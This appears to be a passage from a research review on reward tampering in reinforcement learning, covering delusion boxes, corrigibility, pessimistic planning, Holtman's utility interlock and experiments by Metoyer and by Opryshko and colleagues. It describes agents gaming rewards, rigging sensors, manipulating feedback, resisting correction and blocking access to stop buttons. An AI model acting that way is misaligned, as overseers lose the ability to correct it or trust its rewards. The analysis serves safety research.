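### How the idea developed

In 2007, Schmidhuber proposed current-reward evaluation for programs he called Gödel machines, which could rewrite any part of their own code, including their reward function.

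A year later, Stephen Omohundro argued that an agent planning with a fixed goal has a reason to keep that goal, because it will usually expect worse results by its present goal if its later self acts on a different one. This helps against accidental damage to the goal but is a problem when the designers want to correct a mistake.

In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined a "delusion box", a device that an agent builds around itself to control all the inputs to its reward function. The agent leaves the function intact but feeds it whatever observations earn the most reward. As with the robot that closes its eyes, current-reward evaluation does not prevent this if the function scores predicted observations.

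Bill Hibbard's answer in 2012 was to score the state of the world in place of the evidence about it. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, set out the contrast for a single action a. Let B(s | a) be the probability the agent gives to state s after that action, and B(r | s) the probability it gives to observing reward r in that state. A reward-maximising agent values the action at

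Σ B(s | a) B(r | s) r,

summed over states and rewards. Hibbard's agent has a utility function u that maps states to numbers, and values the action at

Σ B(s | a) u(s),

summed over states. The observed reward does not appear in the second formula at all.

In Everitt and Hutter's example, an agent playing chess receives a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Suppose honest play wins 60% of the time and loses otherwise. The reward-maximiser and Hibbard's agent then both value honest play at 0.2. The agent can also neglect the game and rig its sensor to report a win. The reward-maximiser values this at 1, while Hibbard's agent values it at −1 because the actual game is lost.

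The difficulty is writing u, which has to cover vague aims such as making people happy. It also has to work on the agent's internal representation of the world, which in a neural network even the designers may not understand.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) treats several of these proposals as versions of one method, in which an agent simulates the results of each policy and judges them by its current or its initial reward function. An agent that uses the initial function still depends on its memory of that function, which can also change. The later paper by Everitt and colleagues adds explicit assumptions for each remedy. It also distinguishes agents that consider future changes to their reward function from agents that ignore them, because the two behave very differently when designers try to correct them.

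### Corrupting what the reward function reads

Everitt and colleagues modify their grid to show how input tampering can still occur under current-reward evaluation. The agent now sees only four tiles, and its reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its latest view of the goal area. Stepping on a special tile adds a fake diamond to the view, as if the agent had taped a small picture to its camera. The agent gets the most visible reward by collecting four fakes and then going to the goal area. The reward function is unchanged, and the current function gives the predicted image the maximum reward.

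An agent has less incentive to fool the reward function's camera with pictures if it uses the same camera to navigate, because covering the lens would stop it from seeing where it is going. Ring and Orseau made this point about the delusion box. Designers cannot rely on this, because a robot that needs no further information loses nothing by blinding itself, and many systems compute the reward from separate sensors.

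A more direct response is to base the reward on the whole history of actions and observations. The reward function can then detect that the agent stepped on the special tile just before the diamonds appeared. Everitt and colleagues show that a suitable function exists whenever some deterministic policy reliably does the task, because the function can withhold reward as soon as the agent departs from that policy. In the modified grid, it would give reward only if the agent moved one step up, then right, then stopped. The result is weaker than it seems, since a designer who could write down that policy would not need a reward function. A useful function would have to detect success achieved by any legitimate means.

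One approach, following Hibbard's proposal, is to score the agent's beliefs. A planning agent that sees only part of its surroundings keeps a summary of what it has learned, and the reward function can take that summary as input. In the modified grid, the agent sees the real diamond before any tampering, and it can clear its view later by trying to add a fifth fake. Keeping track of the real diamond therefore helps a world model predict those later views. If the model represents the fake diamonds as fake, the agent gains no reward from them.

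The method works only if the reward function interprets the summary correctly. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a model that stores 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1). After further training, it might store that confidence as (0.1, 0.9). The same reward function would then encourage the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world had changed. The observations must also reveal progress on the task at some point, since the agent cannot hold accurate beliefs about something that never affects what it sees.

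Everitt and Hutter take another approach, which does not require the designers to write the utility function by hand. Their agent learns the function from its rewards, but may take an action only if two probabilities match for each reward in every state the action might lead to. The first is the agent's predicted probability of observing the reward, and the second is the probability implied by its beliefs about which states are truly valuable. Suppose a chess agent does not yet know which positions win, and regards rewards of −1, 0 and 1 as equally likely on the merits of a position. If it is certain that it would observe a reward of 1 after rigging its sensor, the two probabilities for that reward are 1 and 1/3, so the rule excludes the action.

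Everitt and Hutter prove that the value of any action that passes the test does not depend on the observed reward. Designers do not have to list the ways of tampering with a sensor, but they must give the agent two sets of beliefs that agree whenever the sensor has not been tampered with. Everitt and Hutter leave open how to do that robustly, and their analysis covers only a single action followed by a single reward.

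### Resistance to correction

Under current-reward evaluation, an agent judges the future by its current reward function, but its later self will still act on whatever reward function it has by then. Suppose the designers mistakenly give 1 point for rocks and will correct this at step 6. By then the agent may have filled the goal area with rocks, and after the correction it will start carrying them out again.

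An agent that considers such changes foresees this. It plans by backward induction, working out what it would do at the last step under every possible reward function, then at the step before, and so on back to the present. Under its current reward function, the coming correction is a loss. If that loss is 12 points, the agent has a reason to give up as many as 12 points to keep the designers away from the switch. This is Omohundro's argument applied to an agent that does not want to raise its own score by tampering.

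An agent that ignores such changes plans as if it would pursue its present function for the rest of the episode. It sees no loss in being corrected, so it doesn't try to prevent correction, but it doesn't try to prevent accidental changes either. Suppose that in the grid where the switch makes rocks worth 10 points, the shortest route crosses the switch and delivers the diamond at step 4, while the route around the switch takes until step 5. The agent expects 7 points from the first route and 6 from the second, so it walks across the switch. At the next step its function gives 10 points for rocks, so it sets off to collect them. An agent that considered the change would have taken the longer route.

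The shortcut shows how narrow the protection is. The agent has no incentive to change its reward function, but it does so as a side effect of pursuing something else, and then pursues whatever the changed function rewards. Everitt and colleagues conclude that an agent can both protect its reward function and accept correction only if it can tell which changes come from its designers.

Designers would also want more from an agent than tolerance of correction. They would like it to repair a broken communication channel and avoid irreversible steps. An agent that ignores future changes to its reward function does neither. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent of this kind that can start an unstoppable process for making diamonds. It may predict that its user wants only a million diamonds and will try to change the reward function once it has made that many. It starts the process anyway, because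 its present function rewards every diamond.

The kind of agent the designers get may depend on the learning algorithm. Everitt and colleagues cite work by Orseau and Stuart Armstrong on two standard algorithms, SARSA and Q-learning. SARSA estimates the value of an action from what the agent actually does next, so it may learn to account for later changes. Q-learning calculates that value as if the agent will choose the best available action next, so it may ignore those changes.

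For ignoring changes to remove the incentive to tamper, the reward function must also be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If a trading partner can read the function and offers better terms to agents with certain goals, changing the function may lead to outcomes that the current function scores more highly.

To make an agent ignore changes to how it scores its actions, Holtman gives its planner a deliberately false model in which signals from the correction terminal have no effect on the scoring. The real agent carries out the plan that works best in that imagined world, so it has nothing to gain from controlling the signals. But the terminal is made of metal, and a paperclip-making agent might take it apart for material. Holtman suggests putting the terminal far from the factory and supplying more accessible metal near the factory. The false model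 can also mislead the planner about people. In simulations of an earlier version, the people in the imagined world attacked the agent because they had no working terminal, and this affected the real agent's behaviour.

Many designers would rather correct an agent through feedback than rewrite its reward function, but the agent can then manipulate the feedback. Everitt and colleagues give an example in which an agent can take two actions. An expert has already told it, correctly, that the user wants diamonds. Each attempt to find a diamond has a one in four chance of success, so two attempts earn 0.5 points on average. The agent could instead ask a fool, who always says the user wants rocks, and then pick up a rock, which always succeeds. If the latest feedback determines the reward, this plan earns 1 point, so an ordinary reinforcement learner prefers it. An agent that scores the same plan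 using the feedback it already has would give it 0 points.

That second agent cannot anticipate the value of future advice, because it judges every plan by the feedback it has received so far. An agent that treats the intended reward function as a fixed unknown, and feedback as evidence about it, has a reason to seek advice and still rejects the fool. But its designers must correctly specify how feedback relates to what the user wants. In this example, they must tell the agent that the fool's answers carry no information.

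### When the world model is wrong

A planner that chooses the plan with the highest predicted score tends to choose one it has overestimated. Suppose it compares 100 plans that are all truly worth 10 points, and its predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 2. The highest predicted score will be about 15. The overestimate grows as the planner compares more plans, and the model's errors may be much larger for unusual plans because the agent has little experience with them.

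Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, propose that the agent plan for the worst of several plausible worlds. Their agent keeps many world models and updates the probability of each as observations arrive. Before planning, it takes the most probable models, one after another, until together they cover more than a chosen share β of the total probability. It then follows the policy

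π = argmax over π of min over ν of V(π, ν),

where ν ranges over the selected models and V(π, ν) is the discounted return that model ν predicts for policy π. In words, the agent finds the worst prediction for each policy and chooses the policy whose worst prediction is best.

Suppose three models have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. A familiar routine is worth 0.5 under all three. An untried shortcut is worth 0.9, 0.8 and 0 respectively, for an average of 0.79, so a planner that uses the average takes the shortcut. With β at 0.8, the agent considers only the first two models and also takes the shortcut. With β at 0.95, it must consider the third as well, so the shortcut's worst case is 0 and the agent keeps to its routine.

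A sufficiently pessimistic agent might never try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, which may be a person or a policy already known to be safe. At each step the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. It lets the mentor choose the action if that estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the probability of the agent deferring to the mentor falls towards zero.

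Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened. For any such event within a chosen class of complexity, the designers can set β high enough that, with a probability as close to 1 as they like, the agent never causes the event unless the mentor has caused it first. In the rocks and diamonds example, an agent whose mentor never presses the switch would probably never press it either, even though the agent maximises ordinary reward and nobody has described the switch to it. This provides the protection of current-reward evaluation by a different method, and also covers input tampering and failures that the designers have not thought of.

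The guarantee lapses once there is a precedent. If the mentor covers the camera once, the theorem does not rule out the agent doing so afterwards. The proofs also require the agent's models of the world to include the true one, and its models of the mentor to include the mentor's actual policy. A very large set of world models makes the first requirement easy to meet but makes the calculation infeasible in practice. Rewards must also lie between 0 and 1, which amounts to a per-step cap and prevents a single imagined catastrophe or jackpot from having unlimited weight.

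Pessimism has drawbacks even where the calculation is feasible. Cohen and Hutter cite 2003 experiments by Chris Gaskett in which extreme worst-case planning did more harm than good. Earlier methods with milder pessimism assumed that the agent already knew roughly how every state leads to the next, which it could have learned only by visiting the failures it was meant to avoid.

### Foresight in the service of a wrong reward

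Better foresight also makes an agent more effective at pursuing a badly written reward function. If the designers' function rewards rocks, an agent with current-reward evaluation will fill the goal area with them more efficiently as its world model improves. The robot that earns points for using bleach could empty the bottle in its hand with a single step of foresight, and with a month's foresight it could arrange regular deliveries to keep using more.

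In Holtman's example, an agent meant to make people happy is first rewarded for the number of people smiling, and the agent finds that drugs make people smile. The designers then exclude anyone who has taken such drugs from the count and wait for the next loophole. They can recover from a bad reward function this way as long as the agent accepts the correction and does nothing irreversible before it arrives. Better foresight gives the designers less time, because the agent can use its model to find a loophole before it shows any sign of exploiting it.

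One response is to limit how far ahead the agent plans. In the ten-step example, an agent that looks only four steps ahead sees the reward for the diamond but not the reward for the first rock, so it has no reason at the start to press the switch under either objective. Holtman adds that a short horizon prevents an agent from building new capabilities that would help only later, and makes it less urgent to fix errors in how the reward function values the distant future. The agent also gives up honest plans with distant rewards. Developers can impose a related limit during training by giving an action no credit for later rewards, which removes the incentive to learn plans that depend on them.

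### Stopping when a plan looks too good

In Holtman's utility interlock, the agent looks ahead before each action to compute its planned utility U, the expected discounted sum of rewards under the best plan it has found. If U exceeds a set maximum, U_max, the agent switches permanently from "go" to "stop", where it either does nothing or follows a shutdown routine that its designers have prepared. Pressing a stop button or reaching a time limit has the same effect.

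Holtman intends the interlock mainly for an agent whose abilities grow faster than people can supervise. He treats planned utility as a measure of the agent's power, whether from intelligence or resources. Planned utility also rises when the agent discovers a high-scoring exploit. If the agent with the taped pictures scores predicted images, four fake diamonds would score 4 points a step, compared with 1 for a single real diamond. A limit at twice the planned utility of honest work would stop the agent before it carried out the plan.

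An ordinary cap on the total reward leaves the agent running, possibly with an exploit that reaches the cap exactly, whereas the interlock stops the agent when the predicted reward is very high. Neither prevents an exploit that yields no more reward than doing the task as intended.

Reward capping and the look-ahead interlock can also interfere with each other. Suppose a machine makes 10 paperclips a step and the discount factor is 0.99, so its planned utility U is 10/(1 − 0.99), or 1,000, and the designers set U_max at 2,000. If they also cap the reward at 15 a step in the planner, no plan can be worth more than 1,500, so the interlock will never fire. To keep both safeguards, they would have to use the capped reward to choose the machine's actions and the uncapped reward to compute U. They would also have to expect false alarms, since the interlock would stop the machine even if a legitimate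 improvement tripled production.

Like Holtman's correction terminal, the interlock is absent from the planner's imagined world. If the planner took it into account, it could choose plans that stay just below the limit, or look for ways to disable the interlock. Holtman argues that only the imagined agent is maximising the reward, and in its world there is no interlock to remove. Holtman therefore rejects the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would remove the interlock to get more reward, because it confuses the imagined agent with the real one.

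The reply depends on the planner's model being accurate about everything else. If the model underestimates what a plan will achieve, it produces a low U and the interlock does not fire. The agent might also damage the mechanism for an unrelated reason, through a mistaken prediction or a random action taken to learn. Holtman argues that no technique can prove that these risks are zero, and recommends several independent safeguards.

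In his hardest case, an agent plans to threaten people until they help it make paperclips. In the agent's imagined world, the stop button has no effect on it, but people who can reach a button are harder to intimidate, so the plan begins by blocking access to it. If the plan looks likely enough to succeed, its planned utility U exceeds U_max and the interlock stops the agent before its first move. If the expected gain is smaller, U stays below U_max and the agent can go ahead.

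## Experiments in small simulated worlds

Formal arguments show what an ideal optimiser would gain from an exploit. Researchers find out what a learning program actually does by training one in a simulated world where they can compute the true reward. They train it with and without a remedy, and repeat each run from many random starting points, known as seeds.

### Clipped rewards in Atari games

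The longest record of capped rewards comes from Atari 2600 video games, where researchers introduced the cap for reasons unrelated to reward hacking. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained a neural network on seven games. Their deep Q-network, or DQN, uses the screen image to estimate the return that would follow each possible move. The size of scores varies so much between games that one set of training settings could not easily suit them all. Mnih and colleagues therefore changed every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 during training. They still judged the agents by their real scores, and warned that the change could hurt performance because the agent could not tell a large reward from a small one.

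Their 2015 version clipped each reward to the range from −1 to 1, capping both gains and losses at each step. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues pointed out in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) that this changes the objective. Most rewards in these games are larger than 1 point, so the agent learns to score often instead of scoring highly. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost can earn 1,600 points, far more than eating a pellet, but after clipping each is worth 1. The agent trained on clipped rewards showed no preference for ghosts, while an agent trained on the real scores hunted them and scored higher.

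To train on the real scores while keeping the numbers manageable, van Hasselt and colleagues developed Pop-Art, which tracks the average and spread of the returns the network has to predict and rescales them to a standard size. Whenever the scale changes, Pop-Art adjusts the network's last layer so that every prediction, converted back into points, stays the same. In one example setting, rescaled values stay between -100 and 100, however large the game's rewards are. This limits how much a single reward can disturb the network without changing what the agent is trying to maximise.

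The agent with Pop-Art did at least as well as the clipped agent on 32 of 57 games. The median difference was 0.4% in its favour, but there were large differences in both directions on individual games. For example, it did much better in Centipede and worse in Video Pinball. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the reward cap, because the clipped agent also had a limit on the prediction errors used in training.

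Clipping helped in Time Pilot. The agent trained on real scores learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which earns many points and leads to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, and this safer strategy scored more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues suggest that discounting is partly responsible, since both agents considered only rewards within the next dozen or so seconds. If the game score is the true reward and the clipped score is a proxy, then training on the proxy produced more true reward here than training on the true reward.

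*Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) reports a similar result for a single agent that played all 57 games. With Pop-Art, clipping made little difference to the agent's median score, which was 110% of a human player's with clipped rewards and 101% with unclipped ones. Clipping mattered much more for the baseline without Pop-Art, which barely reached 60% with clipped rewards and was close to 0% with unclipped ones.

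Later methods leave the rewards unchanged and compress the quantities that the network predicts. *Horizon Imagination* (2026) trains its value network on sign(x) · log(|x| + 1), where x is the return, and reverses the formula before using the prediction. A return of 1 becomes 0.7 and a return of 1,000 becomes 6.9, so the agent can still tell them apart. Clipping is still used, for example in *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026), which trains on rewards of −1, 0 and 1 but reports the raw game scores. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) objects that clipping hides the difference between rewards of 1 and 1,000 from the agent, even though they may come from very different situations in a game.

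None of these experiments measured reward hacking, but they confirm that a per-step cap shifts an agent towards frequent small rewards, as in the earlier example where a one-point loop beats a 50-point finish. Designers who cap rewards only to stabilise training now have alternatives without this side effect.

### A bounded reward and a reset button

Clipping limits each reward but not the total. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) studied a homeostatic reward that limits the total and tested whether the limit protects the reward from tampering.

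Metoyer's agent has three needs, called explore, grasp and open. Each is a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5 and grows slightly at every step. A view that the agent has not yet seen in the episode reduces the first by 0.1. Picking up an object brings the second down to zero, and opening or closing a door does the same for the third. The drive D is the sum of the squares of the three needs, so it starts at 3 × 0.5², or 0.75. At each step the agent receives the fall in its drive as a reward:

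r = D(before) − D(after).

If the agent picks up a key at the start, the grasp need falls from 0.5 to 0 and the agent earns about 0.25. If it then dropped the key and waited for the need to grow back, it would lose 0.25 during the wait, and picking the key up again would only recover that loss.

The same cancellation limits every policy. Over an episode of T steps, the rewards add up to

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_{T−1} − D_T) = D₀ − D_T.

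The drive can never be negative, so the total cannot exceed D₀, which is 0.75. With a discount factor γ, the return is

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + … + γ^{T−2}D_{T−1}) − γ^{T−1}D_T.

Everything after D₀ is subtracted and none of it is negative, so the ceiling still holds.

Metoyer added this reward to the ordinary reward in two small grid tasks. In DoorKey, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it has to find a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. Success at step t earns 1 − 0.9t/T, where T is the time limit, and failure earns nothing. The agent has seven actions, one of which normally does nothing. In half of the DoorKey comparison, Metoyer made that action reset all three needs to zero. This is input tampering because it changes the needs that the reward function reads. The proof also covers the reset, since zero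 is an ordinary value for the drive.

The agents learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that makes actions more likely when they turn out better than expected. Metoyer ran it with and without a step that rescales the estimates of how much better or worse than expected each action was, so that they have the same average and spread in every batch. The table shows for how many of 20 random seeds the agents solved each task. In the slow setting each need grows by 1/160 per step, and in the fast setting by 1/40.

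| Task and setting | Without the reset | With the reset |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, slow growth, rescaled | 20 | 1 |
| DoorKey, slow growth, not rescaled | 20 | 0 |
| DoorKey, fast growth, rescaled | 11 | 1 |
| DoorKey, fast growth, not rescaled | 20 | 0 |
| KeyCorridor, slow growth, rescaled | 20 | 0 |

In DoorKey, the needs helped agents solve the task until the agents could reset them. 71 of 80 runs solved the task without the reset, and 2 of 80 did with it. With slow growth and rescaling, 11 of 20 agents succeeded on the task reward alone, all 20 succeeded when they also had the needs, and 1 succeeded when they could also reset the needs.

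### Failing a task that was worth solving

An agent can earn more by solving the task. Without solving it, an agent can earn at most 0.75, and the trained agents in DoorKey typically earned between 0.69 and 0.72. Solving DoorKey in 17 steps, the median length of the shortest solution, adds about 0.98 before discounting. Metoyer replayed solutions on 200 layouts of each task and found that, at every growth rate used with the reset, each layout had a solution worth at least 1.462 after discounting. In the best solutions, the agent presses the reset once or twice and then finishes the task.

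On a smaller grid, Metoyer calculated the best policy directly. This policy tampered by pressing the reset once when growth was slow and twice when it was fast, but still reached the goal in both cases. Pressing the reset raised the return by only 0.012 with slow growth and 0.048 with fast growth, compared with reaching the goal without pressing it.

The DoorKey agents with the reset instead acted almost at random. Their median entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices, ranged from 1.84 to 1.94, close to the maximum of 1.946 for seven actions. Although these agents usually took the key (in 73% to 92% of episodes), they seldom got the door open (14% to 17%), and the average episode lasted almost until the time limit. They pressed the reset on only 6–10% of steps with slow growth, less than the 14% expected from random choice, and on 19–27% with fast growth. This was enough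 to collect 93–96% of the maximum reward available from the needs.

Metoyer proposes an explanation but did not test it. An agent that acts almost at random presses the reset often enough to keep its needs low, so it collects most of the 0.75 before it has learned anything. It can then learn little from its needs except when to press. Reaching the goal gives a larger reward but happens rarely, and the frequent small rewards from pressing may outweigh it when training rescales each batch. Capping the reward would not prevent this, because rescaling depends on the relative sizes of the signals in a batch.

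The training records are consistent with this account. All but one of the 80 agents reached the goal at least once, and the median agent did so within the first 1.4% of training. Of the 77 that reached it but did not end up solving the task, only 7 had begun to learn it and then got worse. The other 70 seem to have reached the goal by chance without learning from it. However, the agents also failed without rescaling, as did agents with only the task reward, so these runs cannot show whether rescaling contributes to the failure.

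Agents never gain by abandoning the task under the ceiling of 0.75, so the ceiling passes an analysis of incentives like that of Everitt and colleagues. The PPO agents abandoned the task anyway, which shows that the ceiling was not enough to prevent this. Metoyer did not give any agent unlimited reward for resetting, so the study does not show whether the ceiling reduced the damage.

### Where the ceiling helped

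Another of Metoyer's comparisons is more favourable to a limit on total reward. Some agents without the reset repeatedly picked up and dropped the key. When training did not rescale its estimates, an unlimited bonus for each pick-up led all 20 agents to do this, with about 297 pick-ups per episode. None of the 100 agents with the bounded reward did so under the same training procedure. The bounded reward also penalises the agent as its needs grow, so the two rewards differ in more than the ceiling, but this penalty is how the ceiling works.

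The protection disappeared when training rescaled its estimates. In DoorKey, 9 of 20 agents repeated the pick-up when needs grew by 1/40 per step, and 18 of 20 did so at 1/30. At a growth rate of 1/20, these agents' returns from the needs were negative, between −1.54 and −1.27 per episode, because repeatedly satisfying one need left the other two near their maximum. In KeyCorridor, agents repeated the pick-up early in training, but nearly all of them later stopped.

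Penalizing the reset worked better than capping the reward alone. Metoyer trained 20 agents at each of four penalties per press (0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1) in DoorKey with slow growth and rescaling. One agent solved the task with no penalty, 3 did at 0.01, and all 20 did at both 0.1 and 1. At 0.1, the agents learned more slowly than at 1, and 7 of the 20 still pressed at least once per episode. Metoyer had predicted that most agents would keep tampering and fail at 0.1.

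On the smaller grid, the best policy stops pressing once the penalty exceeds 0.0114, which fits the earlier argument that a cap makes modest penalties effective. But a designer can penalize tampering only after identifying the action that does it, and could often remove that action instead.

The study is a single-author preprint that covers two tasks and one learning algorithm. Metoyer did not vary the setting that rewards PPO for acting randomly, which could matter a great deal when the failed policies are nearly random. The proof and the replayed solutions came after the experiments. Both treat each layout as fully visible, but the agent sees only a 7-by-7 window. Metoyer recorded predictions before each of the main rounds of training and reports every result. The results did not support 9 of the 23 hypotheses, including the prediction that repeated pick-ups would persist in KeyCorridor.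 These problems weaken the explanations more than the main result, since differences as large as 20 successes against 0 or 1 are very unlikely to arise by chance.

### Looking ahead at the effects of learning

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, by Evgenii Opryshko, Umangi Jain and Igor Gilitschenski, uses look-ahead to predict the consequences of learning, rather than the consequences of actions as planners normally do. The agent may find an exploit and receive the reward, but before it learns from that experience, it checks how doing so would change its behavior. The method is a training procedure based on current-reward evaluation.

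The method works with agents that store their experiences and train on samples of them. An experience, or transition, consists of a state, an action, the reward and the next state. The agent also has a reward model, which predicts the reward for an action, and a value function Q, which estimates the return that follows. Here the reward model learns from observed rewards, not from human preferences. The procedure has four steps.

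1. The agent compares the reward it has just received with the reward model's prediction. If they nearly agree, it stores the experience and trains as usual.
2. If they disagree, the agent makes two temporary copies of itself. One trains on the stored experiences alone. The other does the same amount of training with the new experience added to every batch.
3. A world model simulates both copies from the same starting states. The agent scores the results with its present reward model and value function, which stay fixed during the comparison.
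4. If the copy that trained on the new experience scores at least as well as the other, the agent stores the experience. Otherwise it discards the experience and restarts the episode.

The score for a simulated run of n steps is

R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + … + γⁿ⁻¹R(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁) + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ),

where R is the reward model's prediction. In the rocks and diamonds grid, suppose the agent presses the switch, pushes a rock into the goal area and receives 10 points where its reward model predicted −1. The mismatch triggers a check. The copy that trains on this experience learns to collect rocks, and the present reward model still counts each rock as −1. The other copy goes for the diamond and scores higher, so the agent discards the experience.

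Both copies need to train for a long time. Opryshko and colleagues found that comparing the policy immediately before and after a single update did not reliably prevent hacking, because one update barely changes what an agent does. By the time its behaviour changes, the value function and reward model have already learned to rate the exploit highly. Replacing the rewards of rejected experiences with large penalties also worked less well than discarding the experiences. The penalised experiences stayed in the store and made the temporary copies less likely to adopt the exploit, which hid the effect the check was meant to detect.

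### How accurate the score has to be

Opryshko and colleagues prove a guarantee that holds when the agent's estimate of each copy's return is within ε of the true return. The agent rejects any experience if learning from it would lower the true return by more than 2ε, and it never rejects one that would raise the true return by more than 2ε.

The factor of 2 comes from the fact that the two estimates can be wrong in opposite directions. Suppose ε is 3 and the copy without the new experience has a true return of 50, so its estimate is at least 47. If the other copy's true return is 40, its estimate is at most 43, and the agent always rejects the experience. If the other copy's true return is 45, its estimate could be 48 while the first copy's is 47, and the agent might accept the experience.

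The size of ε depends on errors in the reward model and in the value function. If the largest error is ε_R in the reward model and ε_Q in the value function, and the world model is exact, then ε is at most

ε_R(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) + γⁿε_Q.

In most of the grid experiments, γ is 0.95 and n is 30, so ε is about 15.7ε_R + 0.21ε_Q. If the reward model has an error of 0.05 per step and the value function has an error of 1, ε is about 1. The guarantee would then cover any loss greater than 2, and the largest possible return is 20.

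Opryshko and colleagues expect the method to do better than this guarantee in practice, because the same models score both copies and many of their errors cancel out. But the guarantee applies to only one decision at a time. Because the models keep changing as the agent learns, the guarantee does not limit the total loss over many accepted experiences. The proof also does not ensure that ε is small. If a reward model has learned to value an exploit, its error is large and the guarantee is very weak.

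### Seven tasks with planted exploits

Opryshko and colleagues tested their method on four gridworlds and three simulated robots, with 10 seeds for each. Every task contained an exploit that they had taken from earlier work or added themselves. They compared their method with ordinary training on the visible reward and with an "Oracle" agent trained on the true reward. Ordinary agents learned the exploits. Agents that screened their experiences performed about as well as the Oracle in all seven tasks, without access to the true reward.

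The result is less impressive when compared with a simpler baseline, in which Opryshko and colleagues trained the reward model on clean data, froze it, and let the agent train on the model's predictions without checking any experience. The table describes the exploit in each task and the result of freezing the reward model.

| Task | Exploit | Frozen reward model without checks |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | A cell gives 5 points for moves that push the box the wrong way | Matched the Oracle |
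| Absent Supervisor | The agent loses points for taking a shortcut only when a supervisor is present | Far below the Oracle |
| Tomato Watering | A bucket makes every tomato look watered | True performance fell |
| Rocks and Diamonds | A switch makes each rock worth 10 points | Matched the Oracle |
| Reacher (robot arm) | Holding the tip in one small region for 15 steps earns 50 points | Matched the Oracle |
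| Ant (walking robot) | Heavy contact forces at speed trigger a false sensor bonus | Matched the Oracle |
| HalfCheetah (running robot) | Running fast with a lowered front end triggers a false sensor bonus | Matched the Oracle |

Freezing a reward function after training it, one of the ten approaches Amodei and colleagues listed in 2016, was enough in five of the seven tasks. Tomato Watering does not allow a fair comparison, because only the screening agents had a world model that could see through the bucket. Absent Supervisor is therefore the only clear case where screening was necessary. In that task, 9 of the 10 agents with a frozen reward model did worse than the worst Oracle agent.

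The average for Ant also obscures a failed run, in which the agent found and exploited errors in the frozen reward model. Its predicted return rose far above any achievable return, while its true performance collapsed. Planning with an imperfect reward model carries this risk. A ceiling on the predicted rewards would have limited how far the prediction could rise, but Opryshko and colleagues did not test one.

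They also tested whether a penalty for departing from a trusted policy, like that of Laidlaw and colleagues, could have achieved the same result in the gridworlds. For each seed, they looked for a penalty size that would rank the Oracle's policy above both the hacking policy and the cautious starting policy. No such size existed for any seed in Rocks and Diamonds. In Box Moving, one existed for between 0% and 60% of seeds, depending on how they measured the departure and made the policies random. Where the best policy differs greatly from the starting policy, a penalty strong enough to prevent hacking also prevents the improvement. The test compared finished policies without training any with the penalty, so it is evidence about the objective more than about how the method performs in practice.

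### What the screening agent needs

The agent needs starting experiences that contain no hacking, because otherwise it cannot distinguish an exploit from real progress. Opryshko and colleagues built an exploit-free version of each gridworld and trained the agent there first. Data from random movement was enough for the robots, because random movement rarely triggers the false bonuses. In Box Moving, an agent without this preparation did no better than one trained the ordinary way, while 300 preliminary training steps were enough for every seed.

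Screening also makes training slower. With the standard settings for the gridworlds, one check requires 10,000 training updates and 1,200 simulated steps. Checking only surprising rewards reduces the total, but training the robots still took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as ordinary training. For HalfCheetah, the average training time rose from 65 to 272 minutes.

In the main experiments, the agent used the simulator itself as a perfect world model. In Box Moving, Opryshko and colleagues replaced the simulator with a model learned from 50 episodes of random movement, and the agent still avoided the exploit. Both copies of the agent run in the same simulated world, so the model only has to rank them correctly. The researchers did not try a learned model in the other six tasks.

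Tomato Watering needed a special world model, because a model that predicts what the agent will see gives the bucket a high score. Opryshko and colleagues supplied one that tracks which tomatoes are really watered, and screening failed without it. As in the formal argument about input tampering, the model has to predict the actual state of the world, not just what the agent observes.

Early versions of the method failed in ways that might recur in larger systems. When the simulated runs were too short, an honest policy that had to cross low-scoring states to reach a reward looked worse than a hacking policy that stayed where it was. In Rocks and Diamonds, an agent that had already pushed a rock into the goal area could not remove it, so every comparison from that point on gave the same result. Opryshko and colleagues solved this by starting every comparison from the beginning of the episode,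 which requires a world that the agent can restart or simulate from the start.

Screening also cannot help if the reward model learns the wrong objective from the starting data. Opryshko and colleagues cite CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to collect boosts repeatedly instead of following the course. If the designers reward boosts from the start, the reward model learns to assign them high reward, and the check accepts every experience that leads to more of them.

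### The two remedies compared on tampering

Metoyer's reset and several of Opryshko and colleagues' exploits are forms of tampering. The ceiling reduces the reward an agent can get by tampering. Without a penalty for pressing the reset, only 2 of 100 agents with the reset in Metoyer's main comparisons solved their task. Screening leaves the reward from tampering unchanged but prevents the agent from learning from it. In Rocks and Diamonds, tampering made each rock worth 10 points, compared with 1 for a diamond delivered without tampering, and the agents with screening still learned to deliver diamonds.

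However, Metoyer's agents could press the reset from their first step, while Opryshko and colleagues' agents learned from clean data before they met the exploit. The Box Moving agents that lacked this preparation hacked despite the check. Some of the difference in results between the two studies may therefore come from the clean data rather than look-ahead. Giving Metoyer's agents the same preparation, with and without screening, would help separate the two effects, but neither study did this.

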